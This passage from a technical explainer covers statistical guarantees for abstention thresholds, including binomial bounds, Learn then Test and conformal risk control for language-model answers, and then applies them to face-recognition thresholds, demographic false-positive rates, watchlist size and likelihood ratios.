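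Σ (from j = 0 to 20) C(400, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(400 − j) = 0.05.

The solution is about 7.2%. If the operators repeated the test many times with new documents, the bound would fall below the true error rate in at most 5% of the tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) gives the bound in a form that is easier to compute. For k mistakes in n answers and an accepted chance of failure δ, the bound is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, 21, 380) gives the bound for band A.

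They also describe a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error. For band A it gives 11.2%, so the exact bound is much tighter when every answer is either right or wrong.

A short record without mistakes is weak evidence of a low error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10%, the operators need at least 29 answers without a mistake, because 0.9^29 is just below 0.05. For a limit of 1%, they need 299.

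### Choosing the threshold after looking at the labels

The 7.2% bound no longer holds if the operators picked 0.97 because it did best on the same documents. Suppose they try 20 thresholds whose true error rates all lie just above the limit. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. In practice, the thresholds share many answered cases, so their results tend to agree and the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

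The operators could choose the threshold on half of the labelled documents and calculate the bound on the other half. Geifman and El-Yaniv use all the labelled cases for both. Their procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, sorts the cases by score and first tries the middle score as the threshold. If the bound meets the limit, it tries a lower threshold next, and otherwise a higher one. With 1,000 cases this takes ten steps, so each bound is allowed a tenth of the accepted 5% chance of failure, or 0.5%.

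The table shows the cost of this correction for the document classifier, next to that of testing five thresholds at 1% each.

| Threshold | Wrong / answered | Observed error | Bound, one preset threshold | Bound, five preset thresholds | Bound, ten-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 20 / 400 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 8.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.90 | 50 / 600 | 8.3% | 10.4% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 0.80 | 95 / 750 | 12.7% | 14.8% | 15.8% | 16.1% |

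Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to test it, and accepting a 0.1% chance of failure. With an error limit of 1%, the network answered 79% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They tried six limits from 1% to 6%, and the test error stayed below the calculated bound each time.

The published pseudocode returns the last threshold it tried, even if that threshold failed. With the document scores and a 10% limit, it would return 0.90, where the bound is 11.7%. A program should instead keep the last threshold that passed, which is 0.97. The proof also treats the thresholds as if the operators had fixed them beforehand, even though the labels determine which threshold comes next at each step.

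*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the second problem by having the operators list candidate thresholds before they see the labels. For each threshold, the operators calculate the probability of seeing as few mistakes as they did if the true error rate among answered cases were exactly at the limit. A low probability is evidence that the threshold meets the limit. The operators keep the thresholds whose probabilities are low enough after a correction for multiple tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these meet the limit, so the operators need no new data to choose the one with the most answered cases.

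The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Fixed-sequence testing is often less strict. The operators test the thresholds in a preset order, usually from the highest down, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. They can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ.

With an error limit of 11%, the document classifier passes at thresholds of 0.97 and 0.90 and fails at 0.80. The bound at 0.90 is 10.4%, so the operators can use that threshold and answer 60% of the documents. A Bonferroni correction over five thresholds raises the bound at 0.90 to 11.3%, which is over the limit, so they would have to use 0.97 and answer only 40%.

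If the sequence of thresholds starts too high, testing stops at once, because a threshold with only a few answers can't pass. In an experiment on ImageNet, *Learn then Test* therefore leaves out thresholds with fewer than 25 answered images.

Dong and Shinnou prove the same kind of guarantee for language models, using a Bonferroni correction over a preset list of thresholds. Their printed algorithm omits the correction and uses the calibration scores as thresholds, so anyone who copies it gets a weaker guarantee than the theorem's.

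### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For the document classifier, the procedure that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* works as follows:

1. For each document in the calibration set, record a conformity score for its true type, such as the softmax value of that type.
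2. For a new document, calculate the same score for every candidate type.
3. Turn each score into a p-value: (1 + number of calibration scores no higher than the new one) / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration documents.
4. Put every type with a p-value above 0.10 into the set.

Angelopoulos and Bates use the reversed score, one minus the softmax value, and a quantile instead of p-values, which gives the same sets. If the new document is exchangeable with the calibration documents, the score of its true type is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. The true type is left out of the set if its score falls in the lowest tenth, and the chance of that is at most 10%. This guarantee holds for any score, but a useless score leads to large sets.

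Suppose the operators have 99 calibration documents, and a new document gives these results:

| Candidate type | Calibration scores no higher | p-value | In the 90% set | In the 80% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 54 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Receipt | 11 | 0.12 | Yes | No |
| Contract | 1 | 0.02 | No | No |

A system that can give only one answer can abstain unless the set contains exactly one label. Here it abstains at 90% set coverage, because the set contains both "invoice" and "receipt", and answers "invoice" at 80%. A set can also be empty, which means the document looks unusual for every type.

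The p-value of 0.55 isn't a 55% chance that the document is an invoice, because the calculation uses only scores for true types and leaves out how often a wrong type looks equally typical.

Among true types, all p-values are about equally common, so about 10% of them lie between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose 2% of wrong types get a p-value in that range. With two document types, 100 documents would produce ten true types and two wrong ones in the range, so a type with such a p-value would be right 83% of the time. With ten document types, the same 100 documents would have 900 wrong types, 18 of them in the range, so a type with such a p-value would be right only 36% of the time.

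### What set coverage guarantees for single answers

With 90% set coverage, more than 10% of the single answers can be wrong. Suppose the classifier processes 1,000 documents at this coverage and returns a one-label set for 600 of them. Up to 100 sets may miss the right type, and all 100 may be one-label sets. The error rate among answered cases would then be 100 / 600, or 16.7%. If all the misses were in other sets, it would be zero. Set coverage alone therefore shows only that the error rate is between 0% and 16.7%. The high end is plausible because a set with several labels is less likely to miss the right one.

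Set coverage limits joint error, the share of all documents that get a wrong single answer. Each wrong single answer is a set that misses the right label, so with 90% coverage, joint error can't exceed 10% on average. Dong and Shinnou argue that a system that gives one answer or none should instead control the error among the answers it accepts.

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* gives a guarantee on the label sets of accepted cases only. Selection can break exchangeability, because an acceptance threshold set from the calibration cases alone depends on their scores but not on the new case's score. One version of the method therefore recalculates the threshold for each new case, with that case's score included, and gives an exact guarantee on average. The other reuses one threshold, which takes much less computing, and its guarantee holds with high probability. The two versions performed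 almost identically on two datasets.

With this method, the document system could accept 60% of the documents and return sets of types that include the correct one for 90% of those accepted. Some sets might still contain two or three types, so a system that needs single answers has to control the error rate of those answers directly.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal method to any bounded loss that can only fall or stay the same as the system becomes more cautious. Joint error is such a loss, since a higher threshold never adds a wrong answer. Let R̂(τ) be the average loss on n calibration cases at threshold τ, B the largest loss that one case can cause and α the limit. The operators choose the lowest threshold for which

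n/(n + 1) × R̂(τ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

For joint error, a case has a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 otherwise, so B = 1 and the condition becomes

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

At a threshold of 0.90, the document classifier gives 50 wrong answers, and (50 + 1) / 1,001 is 5.1%. This threshold meets a 6% limit but not a 5% limit, although the observed joint error is exactly 5.0%. With the 5% limit, the operators have to use 0.97. At 0.90, 8.3% of the answered cases are wrong, so keeping joint error within 6% doesn't guarantee that at most 6% of the answers users receive are wrong.

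The operators should apply the formula to a preset list of thresholds, because if any number is allowed, there is no lowest threshold that meets the 6% limit. Every value just above 0.80 meets it, but at exactly 0.80 the classifier also answers the inputs in band C and exceeds the limit.

The added 1 treats the new document as if the classifier will get it wrong. This makes the threshold at least as strict as the one the operators would have chosen if they had also known the new document's label. Because the documents are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss at the threshold chosen with all the labels is at most α. A stricter threshold can't raise joint error, so the limit also holds for the threshold the operators actually use. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this procedure is the same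 as split conformal prediction when the loss is whether a prediction set misses the right label.

This guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. A bound with 95% confidence allows at most one calibration set in 20 to produce a threshold that breaks the limit. Conformal risk control allows many more, as long as the average stays within the limit. In an experiment on finding tumours in images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels missed and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded 10%. An operator who calibrates once and uses the threshold for a year may prefer a bound with a stated confidence.

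### Controlling error among answered cases on average

The error rate among answered cases can increase as the threshold rises. If a system gives five answers and one is wrong, the error rate is 20%. If a higher threshold then removes one of the right answers, the error rate rises to 25%. The last step of the proof above therefore fails, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can increase with the threshold, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

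Several recent methods replace the ratio of wrong answers to all answers with a sum. For a limit α, each wrong answer counts as 1 − α, each right answer as −α and each abstention as 0. The error rate among answered cases is at most α exactly when the expected value is zero or less. With a 10% limit, the document classifier passes at a threshold of 0.90, where the total is 50 × 0.9 − 550 × 0.1 = −10, but fails at 0.80, where it is 95 × 0.9 − 655 × 0.1 = 20.

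The sum is easier to handle than the ratio, but it still isn't monotone, because a newly accepted answer may raise or lower it. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed an example with four score bands, 25 calibration cases and an error limit of 20%. An earlier method picks the threshold that accepts the most cases while the sum, plus a small correction, stays at or below zero. In this example, its exact error among answered cases is 20.8%, a small excess that shows the method doesn't guarantee the stated limit in general.

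One way to make the loss monotone is to give each case the highest loss it would have at the current threshold or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that this keeps the finite-sample guarantee. However, it is useless for controlling error among answered cases. A right answer has a loss of −α when the system gives it and 0 when the threshold is high enough to refuse it, so its highest loss is 0. Right answers then can't offset wrong ones, and no threshold passes.

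The alternative is to average the loss across cases at each threshold and then take the highest average over all stricter thresholds, instead of taking each case's highest loss before averaging. This works better in practice, but the guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. Lin and Dong (2026) use this method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*. With the error limit set at 15%, an average of 14.3% of accepted answers were wrong on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. The models answered 46.2% of the CoQA questions and 58.7% of the MedMCQA questions, 6.1 and 7.4 percentage points more than with a Hoeffding bound. These averages don't show how often the error at an individual threshold exceeded the limit.

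**Measuring stability.** Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the expected loss can exceed the limit only by an amount that depends on how far the threshold moves when someone removes one calibration case. If K is the largest such move, counted in places in the ranking, the excess is at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

With a 10% limit and 1,000 cases, an average K of 10 adds 1.8 percentage points. K is usually small if the score ranks well, because the error rate then crosses the limit at a clear point. If the error rate stays near the limit over a wide range of thresholds, one case can move the threshold a long way.

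In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a required accuracy of 90%, Angelopoulos estimated the excess at 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with the uncorrected method and slightly above it with the corrected one. Learn then Test was much more conservative. The 0.6-point estimate comes from the bootstrap, which resamples the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves open whether such estimates are reliable in general.

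Wang and colleagues add that the excess applies to the sum, so it must be divided by coverage to get the excess error among answered cases. An excess of 0.6 points in the sum becomes 1 point at 60% coverage and 6 points at 10% coverage. Angelopoulos states the accuracy guarantee without this division.

Wang and colleagues' method keeps the limit exactly, on average over calibration sets. It starts from a threshold whose expected sum is known to be negative, at most −η per case, and accepts up to h more cases from just below it. A new case falls among these with probability at most h/(n + 1), and each adds at most 1 − α to the sum. The limit holds as long as η covers the resulting expected increase, with a small allowance for the chance that the starting threshold fails its own check.

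Suppose the true expected sum for the documents at 0.97 equals the measured −20 / 1,000, so η = 0.02. With a 10% limit, the method accepts at most 20 more documents from band B. In practice, the operators would need a separate labelled sample to estimate η, and the uncertainty in that estimate would reduce the number further.

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the method with four Qwen language models on three sets of questions. With a 20% error limit, the less strict version raised the coverage of the largest Qwen2.5 model on CommonsenseQA from 67.3% to 77.5%, with an error of 7.8%, far below the limit. The uncorrected method answered nearly every question with an error of 16.0%, so the proven guarantee reduced coverage by more than 20 percentage points. On TriviaQA, where the models made more mistakes, one model answered only 0.4% of the questions.

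Learn then Test answered more questions than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons and tied in three. It also gives a guarantee for the individual threshold, so it is the better choice for most operators. The table compares the results for the document classifier with each method set to a 10% limit.

| Method | What stays within 10% | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error, no correction | Error among answered cases in this sample only | 0.90 | 60% |
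| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | Error among answered cases, with 95% confidence | 0.97 | 40% |
| Conformal risk control | Joint error, on average | 0.80 | 75% |
| Lin and Dong | Error among answered cases, with unlimited data | 0.90 | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues, with η known | Error among answered cases, on average | 0.97, plus up to 20 documents | At most 42% |

Conformal risk control answers the most documents because it limits a different quantity. At its threshold of 0.80, 12.7% of the answers are wrong.

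### What the guarantees assume

The conformal methods need calibration cases that are exchangeable with new ones, and the binomial bound needs independent cases from the same source. Documents that arrive in batches can violate both conditions. If the 1,000 labelled documents come from 20 suppliers, and the classifier tends to be right or wrong on all of a supplier's documents together, those documents carry much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. The bound of 7.2% for band A would then be too low. A change in the documents after calibration also voids the guarantees, unless the operators use methods built for shifting data.

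None of the guarantees covers an individual case or subgroup. Suppose again that half of band B consists of blurred scans and that the classifier gets 27% of them wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, the error among answered cases is still 8.3% overall, but a bound on that figure does not apply to the scans alone. If the system can recognise these scans when they arrive, the operators can use labelled examples of them to choose a separate threshold.

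Prediction sets have the same weakness. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple softmax score tends to give hard subgroups too little set coverage and easy ones too much. They also describe adaptive prediction sets, whose score adds up the softmax values from the most likely label down to the true one. This score is meant to even out set coverage across easy and hard cases, but the guarantee still holds only on average over all cases.

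### When no useful threshold exists

With its 760 right answers, the document classifier can answer at most 760 / 0.9 = 844 documents if at least 90% of its answers must be right, even with a perfect ranking. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, states the general rule. If the overall error rate μ is above the limit α, the system must abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

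of the cases. For the document classifier that is 0.14 / 0.90 = 15.6%. No choice of score, bound or sample size can lower this minimum, so operators should calculate it before they collect a large calibration set.

Kotte also tested how often a threshold can be certified in practice, using six open-weight language models, eight datasets, six confidence scores and limits of up to 20%. A Hoeffding bound certified a threshold for 51 of the 716 combinations. The most powerful method, which is based on a betting strategy, certified one for 80. These included 72 of the 88 combinations in which the loss varied little between cases, but only 8 of the other 628. Thresholds were easy to certify for extracting data in a fixed format, where the average loss was about 3%. Over five random splits of the data, the betting method certified 409 thresholds, and the loss on the test data exceeded the limit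 for only one of them.

The minimum doesn't explain all of these failures. On Natural Questions, where the models got 80% of the answers wrong, a perfect ranking would have let them answer about 22% of the questions within a 10% error limit. No threshold could be certified there even at 20%, because the scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough for the number of labelled cases. Raising the limit to 40% brought the certified share to only 13% for question answering and 28% for recognising names in text. Kotte considers such limits useful for sorting cases by urgency, but few operators could accept them for final answers.

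Kotte also proves a result about systems that keep adjusting their threshold while in use. If such a system receives feedback only on the cases it answers, and the incoming cases may change in any way, no procedure can guarantee an error limit at all times except by never answering. The proof doesn't apply if the system also receives labels for the cases it refused. The document operators could get those labels from the clerks who process the refused cases.

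## Using similarity scores

A face-matching system scores how similar a new photograph is to each reference photograph in a database. It returns the references whose scores reach the threshold, or nothing if none does. The score isn't a probability, but operators can validate the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases, as they would for the document classifier. The error rates hold only for the same version of the algorithm, a database of similar size, images of similar quality and a similar population.

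### What a face-match threshold controls

Tests of face search report two rates:

- The **true positive identification rate** is the share of searches that find the right person, among people who have a photograph in the database.
- The **false positive identification rate** is the share of searches that return anyone at all, among people who have no photograph in the database.

Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. The error among answered cases is here the share of returned matches that are wrong. It differs from both rates because it also depends on how many of the people searched for are in the database. A search that returns nothing is an abstention, but in practice it often works as an answer, because a police officer who gets no alert lets the person walk past.

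A system can rank the right person first in every search and still have no perfect threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NEC's NeoFace system. In every photo search for someone in the database, the right person had the highest score. But in 13 of about 4,000 searches, that score was below 0.653, the highest score of any wrong pair (excluding identical twins). A threshold low enough to accept all 13 would also accept a wrong match. Using one threshold means comparing scores from different searches, which is harder than ranking the candidates within one search.

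### False positives by threshold and group

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory reused photographs from Mansfield's study, taken in July and August 2022. The 401 test subjects, aged 12 to 76, came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. The laboratory put their reference photographs among about 180,000 "filler" photographs from custody records, about 30,000 for each combination of two genders and three ethnic groups. It ran 3,513 searches with the subject's own reference photograph in the database and 3,914 without it.

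| Threshold | True matches found | False positives, all subjects | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

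At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate was 2.7%, but it varied widely by group, from 0.04% for White subjects to 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The figure for Black women comes from only 60 people, so its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%, but even the low end is far above the rate for White subjects.

At a threshold of 0.90, the false positives disappear, and the groups differ in missed matches instead. The system found 97.9% of true matches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. Raising the threshold also gives investigators fewer leads. Liberty Investigates reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces lobbied to reverse such an increase.

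There were no false positives in 3,914 searches, but the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,300, by the exact bound used for the document classifier. That bound assumes the searches are independent, which they aren't, because each subject appears in about ten searches and some faces are more prone to false matches than others. If the sample is taken to be the 401 subjects instead of the searches, up to 0.7% of the population could be prone to false matches at this threshold without any of them appearing in the sample.

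The rates also depend on whose photographs the police submit. At a threshold of 0.70, a search for someone not in the database returned a false match 34% of the time when all six groups were equally common among the photographs. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the groups to match police arrest figures, in which White men are the largest group, the rate fell to 13%. The software, threshold and database were the same in both calculations.

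These results apply to version 5.5 of the software. That version dates from 2020, and Cognitec has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

### How the size of the database changes the rate

A live system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a database of people the police are looking for. If each comparison has a small chance q of a false match, a search against N photographs has a chance of about N × q, so a watchlist ten times as long gives about ten times as many false alerts. The true positive rate hardly changes, because a listed person's score against their own photograph stays the same.

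The National Physical Laboratory used this rule in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The test subjects had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, giving nearly 4,000 chances to recognise them. The laboratory ran the recorded video against a watchlist of about 180,000 photographs and scaled down the false alert rates to match smaller, more realistic lists.

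| Threshold | False alerts, 1,800 images (scaled) | False alerts, 18,000 images (scaled) | False alerts, 180,000 images (measured) | True matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 830 | 1.20% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 | 0.52% | 91.7% |
| 55 | 1 in 57,000 | 1 in 5,700 | 0.17% | 89.3% |
| 60 | below 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.05% | 86.7% |

The figures of 1 in 5,700 and 1 in 57,000 are imprecise because both come from seven false alerts involving only three people. The averages for each group imply that one woman set off five of the seven. The measured rate of 0.17% has a standard error of 0.13 percentage points, so the true rate could be more than twice as high.

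The same threshold can be acceptable for one watchlist and not for another. At a threshold of 50, the scaled false alert rate for Black women was about 1 in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800. National police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000, so the National Physical Laboratory judged the system equitable at 50 with the shorter list but not with the longer one. At 55 it found no statistically significant difference between groups, but this result was based on seven alerts, which are too few to reveal a difference unless it is very large.

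A false alarm rate quoted without the watchlist size can seem too high or too low. Essex Police, which uses the Corsight system, considered lowering its threshold from 55 to 51. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a government adviser said that finding 1.7% more people might not be worth 0.23% more false alarms. An increase of 0.23 percentage points is consistent with the measurements for a watchlist of 180,000 images. With a watchlist of 1,800 images, the increase would be about 0.002 points, or one extra false alarm for about every 43,000 people who walk past.

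### Why thresholds don't transfer between systems

Each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tests the system that the Home Office has chosen for a new national matching service. The system's scores for true matches ranged from 3,981 to 18,922, and the highest score in each search without a true match was between 1,077 and 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 therefore separated all the test searches with a true match from those without one.

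| System | Scores in the tests | Example of a threshold and its result |
|---|---|---|
| NEC, photo search | Highest wrong score 0.653 | 0.70: no false positives |
| Cognitec, photo search | Thresholds from 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.70: false positives in 32.6% of searches |
| Idemia, photo search | 1,077 to 18,922 | 3,500: no false positives and no missed matches |
| Corsight, live video | Thresholds from 35 to 70 | 55: 89.3% of true matches found |

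NEC and Cognitec both use scores that look like probabilities. On nearly the same photographs, a threshold of 0.70 would have stopped every false match with NEC but let a false match through in about a third of searches with Cognitec. Rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't make thresholds comparable between systems. Dividing the Idemia scores by 20,000 would put them in that range, but a threshold of 0.18 would then be enough to exclude every false match.

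Essex Police said in an assessment that it would set its threshold at 0.6 or above to keep false positive rates even across groups. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the NEC test. Essex Police used Corsight, and the NEC test does not show what threshold would suit that system.

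A new version of the same product can also behave differently. An older NeoFace version found about 72% of true matches and gave a false alert for about 1 in 1,000 people, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images. The version Mansfield tested found 89% at the default threshold of 0.60, with an estimated 1 false alert per 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000.

### Image quality and the place of use

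The photographs in these tests were easier to match than many that the police receive. The photographers usually took another picture if the first was blurred or the subject's eyes were shut. They also took the reference photographs within a day or two of the others, so the tests don't measure how ageing affects the systems' accuracy. The gap between Idemia's scores for right and wrong matches could narrow or vanish with security-camera images.

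Crowds also make it harder to recognise people on live cameras. In Mansfield's test, NeoFace recognised 91% of subjects when up to 70 people a minute walked towards the camera and 85% when the street was busier. On the most crowded day, it recognised 77% of people shorter than 170 cm and 91% of taller people, probably because others blocked the camera's view of shorter people.

The biggest difference is between two tests of Corsight at a threshold of 55. Corsight found 89% of people on the watchlist in the laboratory's recorded video but only 50.7% in a University of Cambridge field test. In the field test, 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. An operator relying on the laboratory figure would expect to miss about one in nine people on the watchlist, but the field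 result suggests about one in two.

Harder conditions may also lower false alerts, if poor images lower all the scores. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces after resuming live matching in April 2026 and had no false matches, according to a company announcement in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's estimated rate of 1 in 57,000, about six false matches would have been expected. This doesn't prove that the estimate was too high, because the watchlists may have been shorter than 1,800 images and the passers-by probably differed from the test subjects.

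### The same alert can mean different things

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera. The system finds 89% of those on the watchlist and gives a false alert for 0.017% of the rest, as in the Corsight test with 18,000 images. If 10 of the people are on the watchlist:

- the system finds 10 × 0.89 = 8.9 of them on average;
- it gives 99,990 × 0.00017 = 17.0 false alerts;
- the share of alerts that are right is 8.9 / (8.9 + 17.0) = 34%.

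Only the number of watchlisted people changes in this table.

| People present who are on the watchlist | Right alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 17.0 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.9 | 17.0 | 34% |
| 100 | 89 | 17.0 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 890 | 16.8 | 98% |

Officers see the same kind of alert each time, and the threshold and two error rates don't change. But whether an alert is probably right also depends on the base rate, the proportion of people scanned who are on the watchlist, which testing the algorithm can't measure. With 10 people from the watchlist in the crowd, the share of alerts that are correct would fall from 34% to 23% if the true positive rate were the 50.7% found in the Cambridge field test.

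Reports about the same system can therefore sound contradictory. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that only 8 of 42 matches were correct in six London trials studied by University of Essex academics. That is an error rate of 81% among matches, but false matches would be a far smaller share of everyone who walked past.

A low false alert rate doesn't make a system useful. Rail police in London scanned more than 500,000 faces with only one false match, but the scans didn't lead directly to any arrests (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*).

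### From similarity to a likelihood ratio

The watchlist calculation is shorter with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds that an alert is right = (true positive rate / false positive rate) × odds that the person is on the watchlist.

The ratio in brackets is a **likelihood ratio**. It measures how much more often the evidence occurs when two images show the same person than when they don't. For the Corsight system it is 0.89 / 0.00017, or about 5,200. With 10 watchlisted people in 100,000, the odds before the alert are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives odds of about 0.52 to 1 after the alert, which is a probability of 34%.

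This ratio treats all alerts alike, although a score far above the threshold is stronger evidence than one that barely reaches it. In a rough split of the Corsight results, scores from 55 to just under 60 make up 2.6% of true matches and, with 18,000 images, occur in about 0.0125% of searches for people not on the list. Their likelihood ratio is about 200, compared with about 17,000 for scores of 60 or more. With 100 watchlisted people in the crowd, 84% of all alerts are correct, but only about one in six alerts with scores below 60 is correct. The split uses the same seven false alerts, so it is more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

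Forensic scientists calculate a likelihood ratio for the exact score in a case:

1. They collect pairs of images that show the same person and pairs that show different people, under conditions like those of the case.
2. They score all the pairs with the system used in the case.
3. They estimate how common the case's score is in each group and divide the first figure by the second.

They can also get the ratio from Platt scaling. Suppose they fit the curve to 1,000 same-person pairs and 9,000 different-person pairs, and it gives the case's score a probability of 0.9. The odds are 9 to 1, but before scoring they were 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9 × 9 = 81. Now suppose 1,000 people are equally likely to be the person in a security image. The odds for any one of them start at 1 to 999, and the score raises them to 81 to 999, a probability of 7.5%. The 0.9 was calibrated for the collected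 pairs, but it would be far too high in this case.

An expert therefore usually reports only the likelihood ratio and leaves the starting odds to the court, which weighs the other evidence. The operators of a system that applies Chow's rule have nobody else to supply those odds, so they must estimate the base rate themselves.

### Similarity and typicality

Morrison and Enzinger argued in 2018 that a score used for a forensic likelihood ratio must reflect typicality as well as similarity. Typicality is how common the features of the evidence are in the relevant population. A close match on an unusual feature is stronger evidence than an equally close match on a common one.

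Suppose 90% of people wear shoes with the same sole pattern, and ten rare patterns have 1% each. A print at a crime scene matches a suspect's shoe perfectly. If the pattern is the common one, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.9, or 1.1, and the match is almost worthless as evidence. If it is a rare one, the ratio is 1 / 0.01, or 100. The similarity score is the same in both cases. Two randomly chosen people have the same pattern 0.9² + 10 × 0.01² = 81.1% of the time, so a method that uses only the similarity score gives every perfect match a ratio of 1 / 0.811, or 1.2.

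Morrison and Enzinger simulated data for which they could calculate the correct likelihood ratios, and compared several kinds of score against those ratios. They concluded that scores based purely on similarity aren't suitable for forensic likelihood ratios.

One reply is that the ratio of 1.2 is correct for all pairs that match perfectly, taken together. If half of all compared pairs came from the same shoe, 55% of the perfect matches would too, as the ratio implies. The method is calibrated but gives strong and weak evidence the same ratio, which is the grouping loss described earlier. This reply is a good defence for a system that has to keep its average error low over thousands of cases, but a poor one in a trial, where the court has to judge a single match and the expert could have said whether the pattern was rare.

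A more practical reply is that measuring typicality directly requires a model of how the features vary across the population. Shoe patterns are easy to count, but a face-matching network represents each face as hundreds of numbers, and a bad model of those could do more harm than leaving typicality out. A compromise is to also compare the questioned image with images of many other people, and lower the score if it resembles a lot of them. Developers of speaker recognition systems have long made similar adjustments.

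The face-matching tests support Morrison and Enzinger's concern. With Cognitec at a threshold of 0.80, the likelihood ratio of a match is about 0.994 / 0.099 = 10 for Black women and about 0.987 / 0.0004 = 2,500 for White subjects. The second figure is very uncertain because the standard error of its false positive rate is as large as the rate itself. Still, a match at this threshold is clearly much weaker evidence for some people than for others. An average ratio would overstate the evidence against the people most likely to be falsely matched.

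### Distance from the training data

A classifier can also use similarity to detect inputs unlike those it learned from. A common method measures the distance from the list of numbers that a network computes for an input to the lists for the nearest training examples. Another measures the distance to the centre of each class, adjusted for how spread out the class is. The system abstains if the distance is too large.

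Similarity scores can catch cases that the softmax response misses. A document classifier trained without birth certificates can choose only among the types in its training data, so it may label one an invoice with 95% confidence. The certificate's distance from every training document could reveal the problem.

But a classifier can get unfamiliar inputs right and familiar ones wrong. An invoice in an unusual colour may be far from the training data and still easy to classify, while a receipt laid out like an invoice may be close to many training examples and be misclassified. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 documents in the running example are unfamiliar and the classifier gets 40 of them wrong. Abstaining on all 50 lowers the error rate among answered cases only from 24% to 200 / 950, or about 21%. The other 200 mistakes are on familiar documents, and distance may not help identify them.

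*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* compared confidence scores on mistakes from several causes, including unfamiliar images. The plain softmax response did best overall, even though some of the other methods were designed for unfamiliar inputs. Distance is therefore better as an additional check than as a replacement for the confidence score.

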